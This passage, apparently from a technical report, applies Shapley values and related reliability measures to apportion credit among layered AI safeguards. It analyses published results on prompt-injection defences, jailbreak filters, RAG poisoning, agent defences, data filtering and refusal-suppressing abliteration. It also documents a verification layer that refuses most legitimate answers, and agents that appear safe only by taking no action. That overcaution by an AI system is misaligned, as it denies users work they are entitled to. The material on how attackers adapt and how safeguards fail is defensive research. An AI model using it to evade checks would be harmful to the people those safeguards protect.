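The copies share the 45 units that their team would get for a single classifier. In general, a group's Owen values add up to the Shapley value it would have as one layer, so a team gains nothing by splitting its layer into several within the same group.

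Someone still has to choose the groups, and that choice affects how much credit each layer gets. All three classifiers in the table are identical, but whichever one is grouped alone gets 45. Grouping by type of safeguard could give different results from grouping by the team responsible. The most defensible groups are probably those that match a real decision, such as layers that a developer would buy or remove together.

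### Reporting interactions as well

If a developer publishes the interaction next to the credits, readers can tell the duplicates from the prerequisite pair. With two layers, this is the point interaction, which is −90 for the duplicates and +90 for the prerequisite pair. Readers can then reconstruct the whole table from the two Shapley values and the interaction.

In larger stacks, the interaction between A and B can depend on which other layers are on. Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure*, study an index by Murofushi and Soneda that averages over these possibilities:

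I(A, B) = Σ w(K) × [v(K with A and B) − v(K with A) − v(K with B) + v(K)].

K ranges over all sets of the other layers, and w(K) is the Shapley weight for a stack with one fewer layer. The bracket is the point interaction between A and B when the layers in K are already on. Gutiérrez and colleagues show that the index equals B's Shapley value in a stack where A is always on, minus B's Shapley value in a stack where A is always off.

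This average can also conceal a strong interaction, as it does for the three monitors of which any two are enough for a ban. When the third monitor is off, the other two together remove 90 units that neither removes alone, so their interaction is +90. When the third is on, either of the other two is enough to remove all 90 units and adding the other removes no more, so their interaction is −90. The index averages these to 0 for every pair. Removing one of the three monitors brings back none of the 90 units, and removing two brings back all of them, but a reader who saw only credits of 30 and interactions of 0 would think that the monitors worked separately and that removing one would bring back 30 units.

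Grabisch extended the index to larger groups, and its value for all three monitors together is −180, which does reveal the problem. But a stack of seven layers has 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. A developer who reports the index for groups of every size needs as many figures as the original table contains, and the table is easier to read.

### Barlow–Proschan and Birnbaum importance

Reliability engineers arrived at the same average by asking which component causes a system to fail. In 1975, Barlow and Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure brings the system down. Marichal's *On the use of power indexes in reliability theory* gives the example of a home video system with two players, a television, an amplifier and two speakers. The system works as long as the television, the amplifier, at least one player and at least one speaker work. The television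 and the amplifier each have an importance of 11/30, and each player and each speaker has an importance of 2/30.

These are also the components' Shapley values if v is 1 when the system works and 0 when it doesn't. This holds if each component either works or fails, nobody repairs them, and their lifetimes are independent and follow the same probability distribution. Every order of failure is then equally likely, which is the assumption behind Shapley's average.

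The link can still hold even though removed risk can take values other than 0 and 1. A given configuration of layers either stops a particular attack or doesn't. If adding a layer never lets through an attack that the others would have stopped, each attack that the full stack stops defines a system of the Barlow–Proschan kind. By the additivity axiom, a layer's Shapley value is then the sum of its importance for each of these attacks, weighted by the attack's expected harm.

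Birnbaum's measure, from the late 1960s, describes how much a system's reliability changes when one component's reliability changes (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021, *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*). For independent components, the measure equals the probability that the system works with the component and fails without it. If every other component is as likely to work as to fail, this probability is the Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed to measure voting power. *Reliability importance measures of the components in a system* (2002) covers this correspondence and the one between the Barlow–Proschan measure and the Shapley value.

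The Banzhaf index averages a safeguard layer's incremental credit over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other layers, weighting each set equally. In the video system, the Banzhaf index gives the television three times as much credit as a speaker (9/32 against 3/32), while the Shapley value gives it five and a half times as much. Banzhaf credits needn't add up to the total. With three duplicates, each gets 22.5, so the credits sum to 67.5 instead of 90. But when a layer is split in two, the halves together always get the same credit as the original layer. If two teams have one duplicate each and one team lists its duplicate as two copies, that team still gets 45, although the other team's credit drops from 45 to 22.5.

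Owen found a formula in 1972 that connects most of these measures. It uses the average amount of risk that layer *i* removes when each of the other layers is independently working with probability *t*. For the classifier in the independent barriers, this is 90 − 72*t* units.

| Probability *t* that access controls are working | Classifier's credit | Measure |
|---|---:|---|
| 0 | 90 | First-in credit |
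| 1/2 | 54 | Banzhaf index |
| 1 | 18 | Leave-one-out credit |
| Average over all values from 0 to 1 | 54 | Shapley value |

The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value are always equal for two layers but can differ for three or more. The table also shows a weakness of the Shapley value as a guide to operating a stack. Layers in production work nearly all the time, and if the access controls are up 99% of the time, the classifier removes 18.7 units on average. The Shapley value is much higher because it gives situations in which the access controls hardly ever work the same weight as those in which they nearly always work.

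Marichal and Mathonet (2013), in *On the extensions of Barlow–Proschan importance index and system signature*, extended the index to components whose failures depend on one another. Their formula still averages a component's incremental contributions, but it weights each set S by the probability that S is exactly the set of components that outlast *i*. More likely orders of failure therefore count for more. The results still add up to 1, so the method keeps efficiency, but it gives up symmetry.

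With these weights, the duplicates and the prerequisite pair can get different credits. Suppose layer A fails before layer B 80% of the time. In the prerequisite pair, the first failure brings the system down, so A gets 80% of the credit, or 72 units. With duplicates, the system lasts until the second failure, so A gets 20%, or 18 units. Giving the weaker layer more credit, as happens in the prerequisite pair, is useful to an engineer planning maintenance, but it would be a strange way to reward the team that built the layer.

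The link with the Shapley value can still hold when components are dependent. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the two agree for every system exactly when their weights are the same. This happens, for example, when the components are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers that tend to fail around the same time can meet that condition.

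Their method assumes that no two components fail at the same instant, which excludes some of the failures that matter most for safeguards. For example, the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers for its contractors also turned off the logging. When one event disables two layers at once, there is no order of failure to use in dividing the credit.

### The number of tests

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ configurations. Seven layers have 5,040 orders but only 128 configurations, since many orders pass through the same ones. Testing each configuration with 300 attack attempts, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for the configurations they tested, would take 38,400 attempts. Leave-one-out credits would take 2,400.

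*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) did the full calculation for small systems by testing all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to AI agents. It found 183 violations of diminishing returns, where a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. Adding whichever component looks best at each step is therefore an unreliable way to choose a combination. A developer could learn this from the full table of results but not from the five Shapley values.

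For larger stacks, a developer can draw orders at random and average each layer's credit over them. Each order requires testing at most n − 1 new configurations, because all orders start with no layers and end with the full stack. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it requires four times as many orders.

Gutiérrez and colleagues give a formula for the sample size needed to estimate interactions, and the same reasoning works for Shapley values. Suppose a layer's credit can be anywhere from 0 to 90 units depending on the order. In the worst case, it is 0 in half the orders and 90 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 45. To get within 5 units of the true average with 95% confidence, the developer needs (1.96 × 45 ÷ 5)², or about 312 orders. With seven layers, testing all 128 configurations would take less work. With twenty layers, 312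 orders would require testing fewer than 6,000 of the more than one million configurations. This calculation treats each v(S) as exact, so errors in measuring the risk would add to the uncertainty.

If all the layers are independent barriers, their separate miss rates are enough to calculate each layer's credit. In an example with 100 players, Wei and Wei's method for doing this took 18,000 arithmetic operations and left an error below 0.0000004, while sampling 100,000 orders took 40 million operations and left an error of 0.00079. A developer with 100 layers would also need only 100 measurements instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But the layers may not be independent. Yang's two AI judges missed the same actions nearly five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

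## One three-layer defence, credited by every method

Evaluations of layered defences rarely report results for every configuration. Ahmed and colleagues report all of them for their chatbot defence. L1 screens the user's message, L2 protects the operator's instructions from being overridden, and L3 audits the reply.

The chatbot answered customer-support questions using a library of 500 documents. Ahmed and colleagues ran it on three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) and tested each configuration with 284 attacks, 184 in the user's message and 100 hidden in a document that the chatbot retrieved. Each attack was a single message written in advance, so the attacker never adapted to the defence. The rates are averages over the three models.

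| Layers switched on | Attack success | Points removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.4% | 0 |
| L1 | 44.2% | 27.2 |
| L2 | 51.8% | 19.6 |
| L3 | 38.6% | 32.8 |
| L1 and L2 | 31.5% | 39.9 |
| L1 and L3 | 26.7% | 44.7 |
| L2 and L3 | 22.4% | 49.0 |
| All three | 11.3% | 60.1 |

The paper reports how well each layer works alone but gives no Shapley values. The credits below come from applying the three methods to the paper's eight attack success rates.

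### Credits in percentage points

Three layers have six possible orders, and each order divides the same 60.1 points differently.

| Order | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L1, L2, L3 | 27.2 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| L1, L3, L2 | 27.2 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| L2, L1, L3 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| L2, L3, L1 | 11.1 | 19.6 | 29.4 |
| L3, L1, L2 | 11.9 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| L3, L2, L1 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 32.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 |

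The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | L1 | L2 | L3 | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-in | 27.2 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 79.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 11.1 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 46.7 |
| Shapley value | 18.1 | 16.5 | 25.5 | 60.1 |

L3 ranks first by every method, but the order of L1 and L2 depends on the method. L1 reduces risk by 7.6 points more than L2 when each works alone, but removing L2 from the full stack raises risk by 4.3 points more than removing L1. With three layers, the difference between two layers' Shapley values is always the average of these two gaps, so L1's value is higher by (7.6 − 4.3) ÷ 2, or 1.65 points.

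Ahmed and colleagues advise operators who can install only two layers to choose L2 and L3. If the table is accurate, this is the right choice, because that pair lets through the fewest attacks, 22.4%. Choosing the two layers with the highest first-in credits, or the two with the highest Shapley values, would mean installing L1 and L3, which let through 26.7%.

The paper claims that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. Measured in points, this is false for the first-in credits the paper lists, which add up to 79.6, but true for leave-one-out credits, which add up to 46.7. The paper also cites the full stack's 11.1-point lead over the best pair as evidence that the layers complement one another. But that lead is L1's leave-one-out credit, which shows only that L1 still adds something when the other two layers are on.

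### Credits as factors

The full stack cuts attack success by a factor of 6.32. On this scale, the Shapley value averages the logarithms of each layer's factors, and the last column shows each layer's share of the logarithm of 6.32.

| Layer | Factor when alone | Factor when added last | Shapley factor | Shapley share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L1 | 71.4 ÷ 44.2 = 1.62 | 22.4 ÷ 11.3 = 1.98 | 1.70 | 28.9% |
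| L2 | 71.4 ÷ 51.8 = 1.38 | 26.7 ÷ 11.3 = 2.36 | 1.72 | 29.3% |
| L3 | 71.4 ÷ 38.6 = 1.85 | 31.5 ÷ 11.3 = 2.79 | 2.16 | 41.8% |
| Product or total | 4.12 | 13.06 | 6.32 | 100% |

L2 now edges ahead of L1, so even the Shapley ranking of these two layers depends on the scale.

Each layer removes fewer percentage points of attack success when it is added last than when it works alone, but it cuts attack success by a larger factor. Independent barriers with the same separate factors would together let through 17.3% of attacks instead of 11.3%. In factors, the paper's claim about the combined effect is therefore true if "individual contribution" means what a layer does alone, because the separate factors multiply to 4.12 and the full stack reaches 6.32. The claim is false if the term means what the stack loses without that layer. In points, the two results are reversed.

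One likely reason is that the layers specialise. L1 reads only the user's message, so it can't stop an attack hidden in a document. Once L2 and L3 have stopped many of those, the direct attacks that L1 can stop may make up more of what remains. L1 cuts attack success by a factor of 1.64 after L2 but only 1.45 after L3, perhaps because L1 and L3 catch many of the same direct attacks. The clearest gain from combining layers comes from L2 and L3, whose joint factor of 3.19 is 25% more than their separate factors predict.

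### Which differences survive sampling error

Small evaluations give wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats this warning from earlier work on language models. With 284 attacks, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

The right margin of error for these averages depends on how similarly the three models behave. If an attack that works on one model always works on the other two, the extra models add no information and the sample size is effectively 284. If the results for different models are independent, the sample size is 852. The table shows the margins under both assumptions, treating errors in different configurations as independent.

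| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin with 284 | Margin with 852 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-in, L1 over L2 | 7.6 | ±8.2 | ±4.7 |
| First-in, L3 over L1 | 5.6 | ±8.1 | ±4.7 |
| First-in, L3 over L2 | 13.2 | ±8.1 | ±4.7 |
| Leave-one-out, L2 over L1 | 4.3 | ±7.1 | ±4.1 |
| Leave-one-out, L3 over L1 | 9.1 | ±7.3 | ±4.2 |
| Leave-one-out, L3 over L2 | 4.8 | ±7.5 | ±4.3 |
| Shapley, L1 over L2 | 1.65 | ±5.4 | ±3.1 |
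| Shapley, L3 over L1 | 7.35 | ±5.4 | ±3.1 |
| Shapley, L3 over L2 | 9.0 | ±5.5 | ±3.2 |

L3's lead in Shapley value exceeds the margin whether the models are independent or behave alike. The gap in Shapley value between L1 and L2 doesn't exceed it in either case, so ranking them would be a mistake. The reversal between first-in and leave-one-out credit requires two gaps to be real. Both exceed the margin if the models are independent, one of them by only 0.2 points, but neither does if the models behave alike.

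On the factor scale, L2's increase from 1.38 to 2.36 is too large to be chance under either assumption. L3's increase is only just too large to be chance with a sample of 284, and L1's could be chance even with a sample of 852.

These margins are probably too wide, because every configuration faced the same attacks. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents, accounts for this with a McNemar test, which compares results attack by attack and uses only the attacks on which two conditions disagree. Ahmed and colleagues don't publish results for each attack, so nobody can run this test from the paper, and the difference could turn out to be significant or not. For example, one model has success rates of 26.7% and 22.4%, or 76 and 64 successful attacks. If the second configuration stops 12 attacks that the first lets through, and also stops everything the first stops, the p-value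 is about 0.0005. If the two disagree on 68 attacks, split 40 to 28, the p-value is about 0.18.

Differences between runs can also come from details unrelated to the defence. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, repeated a test of 400 attacks on AI agents and changed only the hash seed, a programming-language setting that happened to alter the order in which an agent received its tools. Changing the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's results and moved its overall attack success rate by up to 5 points. For one agent, the same defence appeared to cut attack success by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.

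Ahmed and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero to make the answers repeatable. But a repeatable result can still depend on an arbitrary choice, as Bounite and Iklassov's did whenever they fixed the seed. A chatbot without tools may be less sensitive to such choices than their agents. Still, an unexplained shift of 5 points would be larger than the leave-one-out gap between L1 and L2.

### Problems that a larger sample would not solve

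L3's lead is the most statistically secure result, but L3 shares some of its tests with the grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. L3 blocks a reply whose similarity to the operator's secret instructions reaches 0.85, and the grader counts a leak at the same threshold. Both also use a classifier called Llama Guard 2 to detect harmful content. If Llama Guard 2 misses a harmful reply, L3 lets it through and the grader records a failed attack. In a check of 100 samples, the graders agreed closely with a human annotator, so the effect may be small, but it would still favour L3 over the other two layers.

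*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. The overlap between L3 and its grader is a problem of measurement validity.

L1 may have an advantage too. It includes a small classifier that Ahmed and colleagues trained on part of the same dataset. Much of that dataset consists of AI-written rewordings of other attacks in it, and they don't say whether they kept all versions of an attack together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, L1 was tested on attacks that closely resembled its training examples, and the 284 test attacks provide less independent evidence than 284 unrelated attacks would. The dataset's reported size is also inconsistent, since the sources in the text add up to 2,240 attacks but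 the paper's table lists 2,840.

L1's credit also depends on the mixture of attacks. Since L1 does nothing about hidden documents, all 18.1 points of its Shapley value come from the 65% of attacks that were direct. If half the attacks had been direct and nothing else had changed, its credit would have been 14.0.

The same eight configurations have false positive rates, the share of harmless queries that the defence blocks or alters. The rate is 5.1% for L1 alone, 1.3% for L2 alone, 6.7% for L3 alone and 4.8% for the full stack. Every pair of layers has a higher rate than the full stack, so leave-one-out credits each layer with reducing false positives. But L1 screens messages before the other layers act, so it can only add false positives, and the full stack should block or alter at least the 5.1% that L1 does alone. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low figure to L2 letting fewer injections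 reach L3, but harmless queries contain no injections. The gap between 4.8% and 5.1% is less than one query in the test set of 224, but it is a reason not to base usability credits on this table.

Averaging over models can hide a more serious problem. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) attacked teams of AI operators running a simulated nuclear power plant, and counted an attack as successful if the plant lost a critical safety function. It tested a set of ten policy checks and an AI safety adviser, separately and together, with 72 attack sessions for each combination. These are the results when the plant starts in normal operation.

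| Safeguards switched on | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Policy checks | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Safety adviser | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the Shapley values are about 14 points for the adviser and 11 for the policy checks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, both are about −2.5, because attacks succeeded more often with both safeguards than with neither. Averaging the two models gives about 6 and 4 points, which would suggest that both safeguards are useful with either model.

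Adding the adviser to the policy checks cut attack success by 19.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chance could explain the increase, but it is a poor explanation for the difference between the models. Lee and colleagues found in the logs that the adviser running on Claude Haiku 4.5 approved many requests that the one running on GPT-5.4 mini vetoed. They used a single seed and generated new attacks for each model, so the experiment needs repeating to confirm the exact figures. Ahmed and colleagues show results for each model only in a chart of selected configurations, which isn't enough to calculate separate credits for each model.

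### A layer that earns its credit by refusing

So far, credit has measured only the reduction in successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) also tests all eight configurations of a three-layer defence, and records whether users still get correct answers. The system answers questions about UK building regulations from official documents and from a graph of facts extracted from them. The attacker plants documents to make the system give a wrong value, such as the wrong width for an escape stair.

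The retrieval layer drops passages from documents that are not on an approved list. The graph layer removes facts that contradict a table of official values. The generation layer checks each sentence of the answer against the evidence it cites and withholds any answer it can't confirm. The experiment used 72 questions targeted by the attacker, each asked three times. An attack counted as successful only if the answer included the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal.

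| Layers switched on | Attack success | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 44.9% | 0% |
| Generation | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 84.3% | 0.9% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 19.4% | 76.9% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 6.9% | 68.5% |
| All three | 0% | 16.7% | 79.6% |

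The Shapley values for the two outcomes, calculated from He's unrounded rates, are very different.

| Layer | Attack success removed, in points | Correct answers gained, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retrieval | +9.3 | +26.8 |
| Graph | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Generation | +6.7 | −52.4 |
| Full stack | +15.7 | −25.5 |

The generation layer gets nearly three quarters as much credit as the retrieval layer when judged by attack success, but it is by far the most harmful layer when judged by correct answers. The two credits use the same method on the same runs, and differ because a refusal counts as a failed attack in one column and as a missing answer in the other.

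In the main set of runs, the layer refused only because it couldn't confirm an answer, never because it found that the evidence contradicted one. When used alone, it cut correct answers on questions the attacker had not targeted from 89.7% to 15.4%. The software identified its sources only by file, so the layer compared each sentence with many unrelated passages. A checker with exact references might do much better, and He does not treat this as a test of what such a layer could detect.

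The loss of correct answers is much too large to be noise. He repeated the experiment twice after correcting parts of the defence, and no configuration with the generation layer got more than 14.4% of the targeted questions right. The graph layer's credits, by contrast, are smaller than the differences between repeat runs with no defence.

The retrieval layer's Shapley value of 26.8 points doesn't match what the layer adds in any actual configuration. The layer adds 43.5 points alone, 39.4 alongside the graph layer, 14.8 alongside the generation layer and 9.7 alongside both. For this reason He rejects any single figure for a layer's contribution that doesn't state which other layers are on.

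AI agents can cause the same confusion by doing nothing. In the cases where Bounite and Iklassov could credit a defence with reducing attacks, between 35% and 69% of the attacks it stopped ended with the agent using no tools. The benchmark counted these as failed attacks, whether or not the agent could still do its job.

Two layers that look identical on one outcome can differ on another. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested all eight configurations of a three-layer defence for agents that use tools. Path confinement blocks actions that could carry secrets or an attacker's influence to a harmful result. Authority verification checks each action against what the user authorised. An adaptation layer tries to prevent needless refusals. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attack success was 37.4% with no layers, 33.3% with only the adaptation layer, and zero in the six configurations that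 included path confinement, authority verification or both.

| Layer | First-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley, attack success removed | Shapley, tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Path confinement | 37.4 | 0 | 18.0 | −31.2 |
| Authority verification | 37.4 | 0 | 18.0 | +20.6 |
| Adaptation | 4.1 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.9 |

On attack success, the first two layers behave exactly like the duplicates in the standard cases. But the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with no defence, 64.6% with authority verification alone and only 13.6% with path confinement alone. Authority verification gets positive credit for completed tasks, even though it reduces them when used alone, because it can restore authorised actions that path confinement has blocked. The two layers are also not duplicates on another benchmark, PASB, where path confinement alone cut attack success only from 41.4% to 31.0%, while authority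 verification cut it to zero.

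## When a layer's contribution cannot be measured or is not defined

Developers usually know v(S), the risk that a set of layers S removes, for only some sets. For some sets, v(S) also has no single correct value until someone specifies who the attackers are and what they do when a layer stops them.

### Attackers who switch routes

Suppose an attacker has two routes to the same harm, asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions or getting an AI agent to do the work. Layer A completely blocks the chatbot route and layer B completely blocks the agent route. With no layers, the risk is 100 units.

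| Layers switched on | Removed if half the attackers always use each route | Removed if attackers use whichever route is open |
|---|---:|---:|
| A only | 50 | 0 |
| B only | 50 | 0 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 |

If two layers block different routes, their credits add up as long as attackers stick to their routes. But if attackers switch, blocking one route only sends them all to the other, so the layers become a prerequisite pair, in which neither reduces risk without the other.

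Some real attackers would probably switch and others would not. If a share *s* of them would switch, each layer removes 50 × (1 − *s*) units alone and 50 × (1 + *s*) units when added last. With 60% switching, each layer removes 20 units alone and 80 when added last. The Shapley value of each layer is 50 units for any *s*.

The same thing can happen with real filters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested several input filters against several automated attacks. The table shows single-attempt success rates for two of the attacks on one model. One of the two filters shown measures perplexity (how statistically unusual a text is), and the other is labelled PG. The last two columns combine the results for the two attacks.

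| Filters switched on | First attack | Second attack | Attackers split evenly | Attackers use the better attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 83.3% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Perplexity | 83.3% | 0.7% | 42.0% | 83.3% |
| PG | 0% | 36.3% | 18.2% | 36.3% |
| Both | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With an even split, the point interaction is −21, so the filters overlap. If attackers choose the attack that works better against the filters in place, the interaction is +36. In that case, the perplexity filter removes nothing by itself but removes 36 points when PG is already on.

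Many published figures come from attackers who could not adapt their attacks to the defences. *CivicShield* (2026) collects earlier results, including those for twelve defences whose developers claimed near-zero attack success. Attackers who adapted to those defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the three-layer chatbot study, Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew L1's patterns and thresholds could write messages that avoid both. L1's Shapley value of 18.1 points therefore applies to attackers without that knowledge, and nobody has measured the value for attackers who have it.

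The value of v(S) depends on the attack, what the attackers know about the safeguards, and what else they could try.

### When some configurations are missing

Suppose Ahmed and colleagues had tested only five of their eight configurations: the undefended chatbot, the full stack and the three stacks with one layer missing. They would still know every leave-one-out credit exactly. But L1's Shapley value also depends on what each layer removes alone:

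φ(L1) = v(L1)/3 + [39.9 − v(L2)]/6 + [44.7 − v(L3)]/6 + [60.1 − 49.0]/3.

The known terms add up to 17.8, which leaves

φ(L1) = 17.8 + v(L1)/3 − [v(L2) + v(L3)]/6.

If we assume only that adding a layer never raises risk, L1 alone can't remove more risk than L1 and L2 do together, so v(L1) is between 0 and 39.9. For the same reason, v(L2) can't exceed 39.9 and v(L3) can't exceed 44.7.

- L1's credit is highest if it removes 39.9 points alone and the other two remove nothing alone. That gives 17.8 + 13.3 = 31.1 points.
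- Its credit is lowest if it removes nothing alone and the others remove 39.9 and 44.7. That gives 17.8 − 14.1 = 3.7 points.

By the same calculation, L2's credit could be from about 6 to 33 points and L3's from about 9 to 37. Any of the three layers could rank first. Also measuring L1 alone, with a result of 27.2 points, would narrow the range for its credit considerably, to between 12.8 and 26.9 points.

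A stronger assumption can narrow the range, but it may be wrong. If every layer had diminishing returns, so that it never removed more when added to a larger set, L1's credit would have to be between 11.1 and 17.8 points, but the full data give 18.1. The assumption fails because L2 removes 12.7 points when added to L1 but 15.4 when added to L1 and L3. Sampling error could explain a difference that small, but an analyst with only the five tests could not have checked whether the assumption held.

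Even the weaker assumption is not always safe to make. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the success rate of a third attack rose from 59.8% to 64.0% with the perplexity filter alone and to 63.0% with PG alone, but fell to 42.8% with both. The increases may be noise. In the simulated nuclear plant, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 also succeeded more often with both safeguards on than with neither.

Some configurations go untested because running them is expensive or dangerous. First-in credits and Shapley values require results for the least protected configurations, which are the riskiest to run. The blog rud.is (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one challenge 122 times with internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets, and in the most serious case an agent tried to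 attack the open-source software supply chain. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions.

### Safeguards built into the model

A developer can switch off a classifier without changing the model, but to find out what safety training contributes, the developer has to train another model without it. The other layers may not work the same way on that model. For example, it would need a new version of the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so removing the training would change two layers at once.

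O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did train the extra models, to test whether a model would lack dangerous biological knowledge if developers removed the relevant documents from its training data. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. To keep the amount of training equal, they trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text more than once.

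They then tested the filter in combination with two later defences. Circuit breaking fine-tunes a model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful text. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity during fine-tuning so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbances.

These results come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's web page for the released models. The two tests cover harmless biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons, so lower scores are safer. One test has 868 multiple-choice questions. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

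| Safeguards applied | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Filter and circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Filter and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.76% | 23.98% |

On the multiple-choice test, the filter's credit is 7.60 points by itself, 4.49 after circuit breaking, and −0.34 after circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. The negative figure is a difference of three questions out of 868 and is best read as zero. Part of the decline comes from the test, because a model that already scores close to 25% has almost no detectable knowledge left for the filter to remove.

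On the multiple-choice test, the Shapley value is 6.0 points for the filter and 11.9 for circuit breaking. On the other test, the values are 7.4 and 2.8. Which safeguard gets more credit therefore depends on the format of the questions, even though the four models are the same.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker can do. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, while those with circuit breaking mostly couldn't. But the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the models were fine-tuned on unrelated text. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

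Measuring the filter's contribution took about 120 times as much computation as applying it. Each comparison model required a full training run, while the most computationally demanding version of the filter added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. For a frontier model, this could require training a second one. O'Brien and colleagues also used small models that had no instruction training. Each configuration in the table is a single trained model, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

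Comparing training ingredients costs less on smaller models, but the results can depend just as much on the attacker. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their safety training, before and after editing each version's internal activity to suppress refusals. The version that refused harmful prompts most often before the edit refused far fewer afterwards, while the version trained with all the ingredients barely changed. Someone who can only send messages to a model can't make that edit, so the best training may differ between a downloadable model and one that the developer hosts.

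### People who go elsewhere

Identity checks and vetting change who tries to misuse a model. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, measures little of this effect because the company gives its testers accounts. Usage logs don't show who was deterred, because someone who gives up before applying leaves no record.

Blocked users may also move to another model. Suppose identity checks stop people responsible for 20 units of risk, but half of that risk returns because they get the same help elsewhere. The risk from the developer's model falls by 20 units, but total risk falls by only 10. The developer could defend either figure, depending on whether it is reporting the risk from its own model or the total risk.

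If everyone blocked by one company's identity checks moved to its competitor, the two companies' checks would work like the layers on the two routes. Neither company's checks would reduce total risk until the other company had them too. The credit for one company's layer would then depend on the other company's stack, which the first company doesn't control and can't test.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report makes a related distinction between marginal risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk, which is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. It also notes that how much of an attack's damage is attributable to AI depends on what the attacker would have done otherwise. In the two-company example, industry-wide checks remove all of the absolute risk, but the first company's checks remove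 no marginal risk if its competitor has no checks.

The attacker's alternatives also affect how much a successful test attack matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for dangerous documents and give them to a model could simply read them. The filter does poorly on a test that supplies those documents, but the model may add little to what the attacker already has. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* tries to estimate this added capability, called uplift, by examining how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of real operations. Even a good estimate of uplift would apply to the model with its safeguards on, not to each layer.

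### Harms too rare to count

Catastrophes from AI misuse are too rare to count the way epidemiologists count cases of disease. Suppose a stack of safeguards cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% without the stack and 99% with it. Ten such years would therefore be very weak evidence that the stack worked, and even weaker evidence about any one layer.

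Companies therefore rely on judgement. Anthropic's February report rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web. These ratings probably reflect accurately how little anyone knows, but nobody can subtract one from another to get v(S).

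Test results are easier to subtract, but converting them into risk requires a model of how harm happens. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper about classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, uses a simple model in which making a weapon takes a series of steps. It assumes, based on the most successful tester, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

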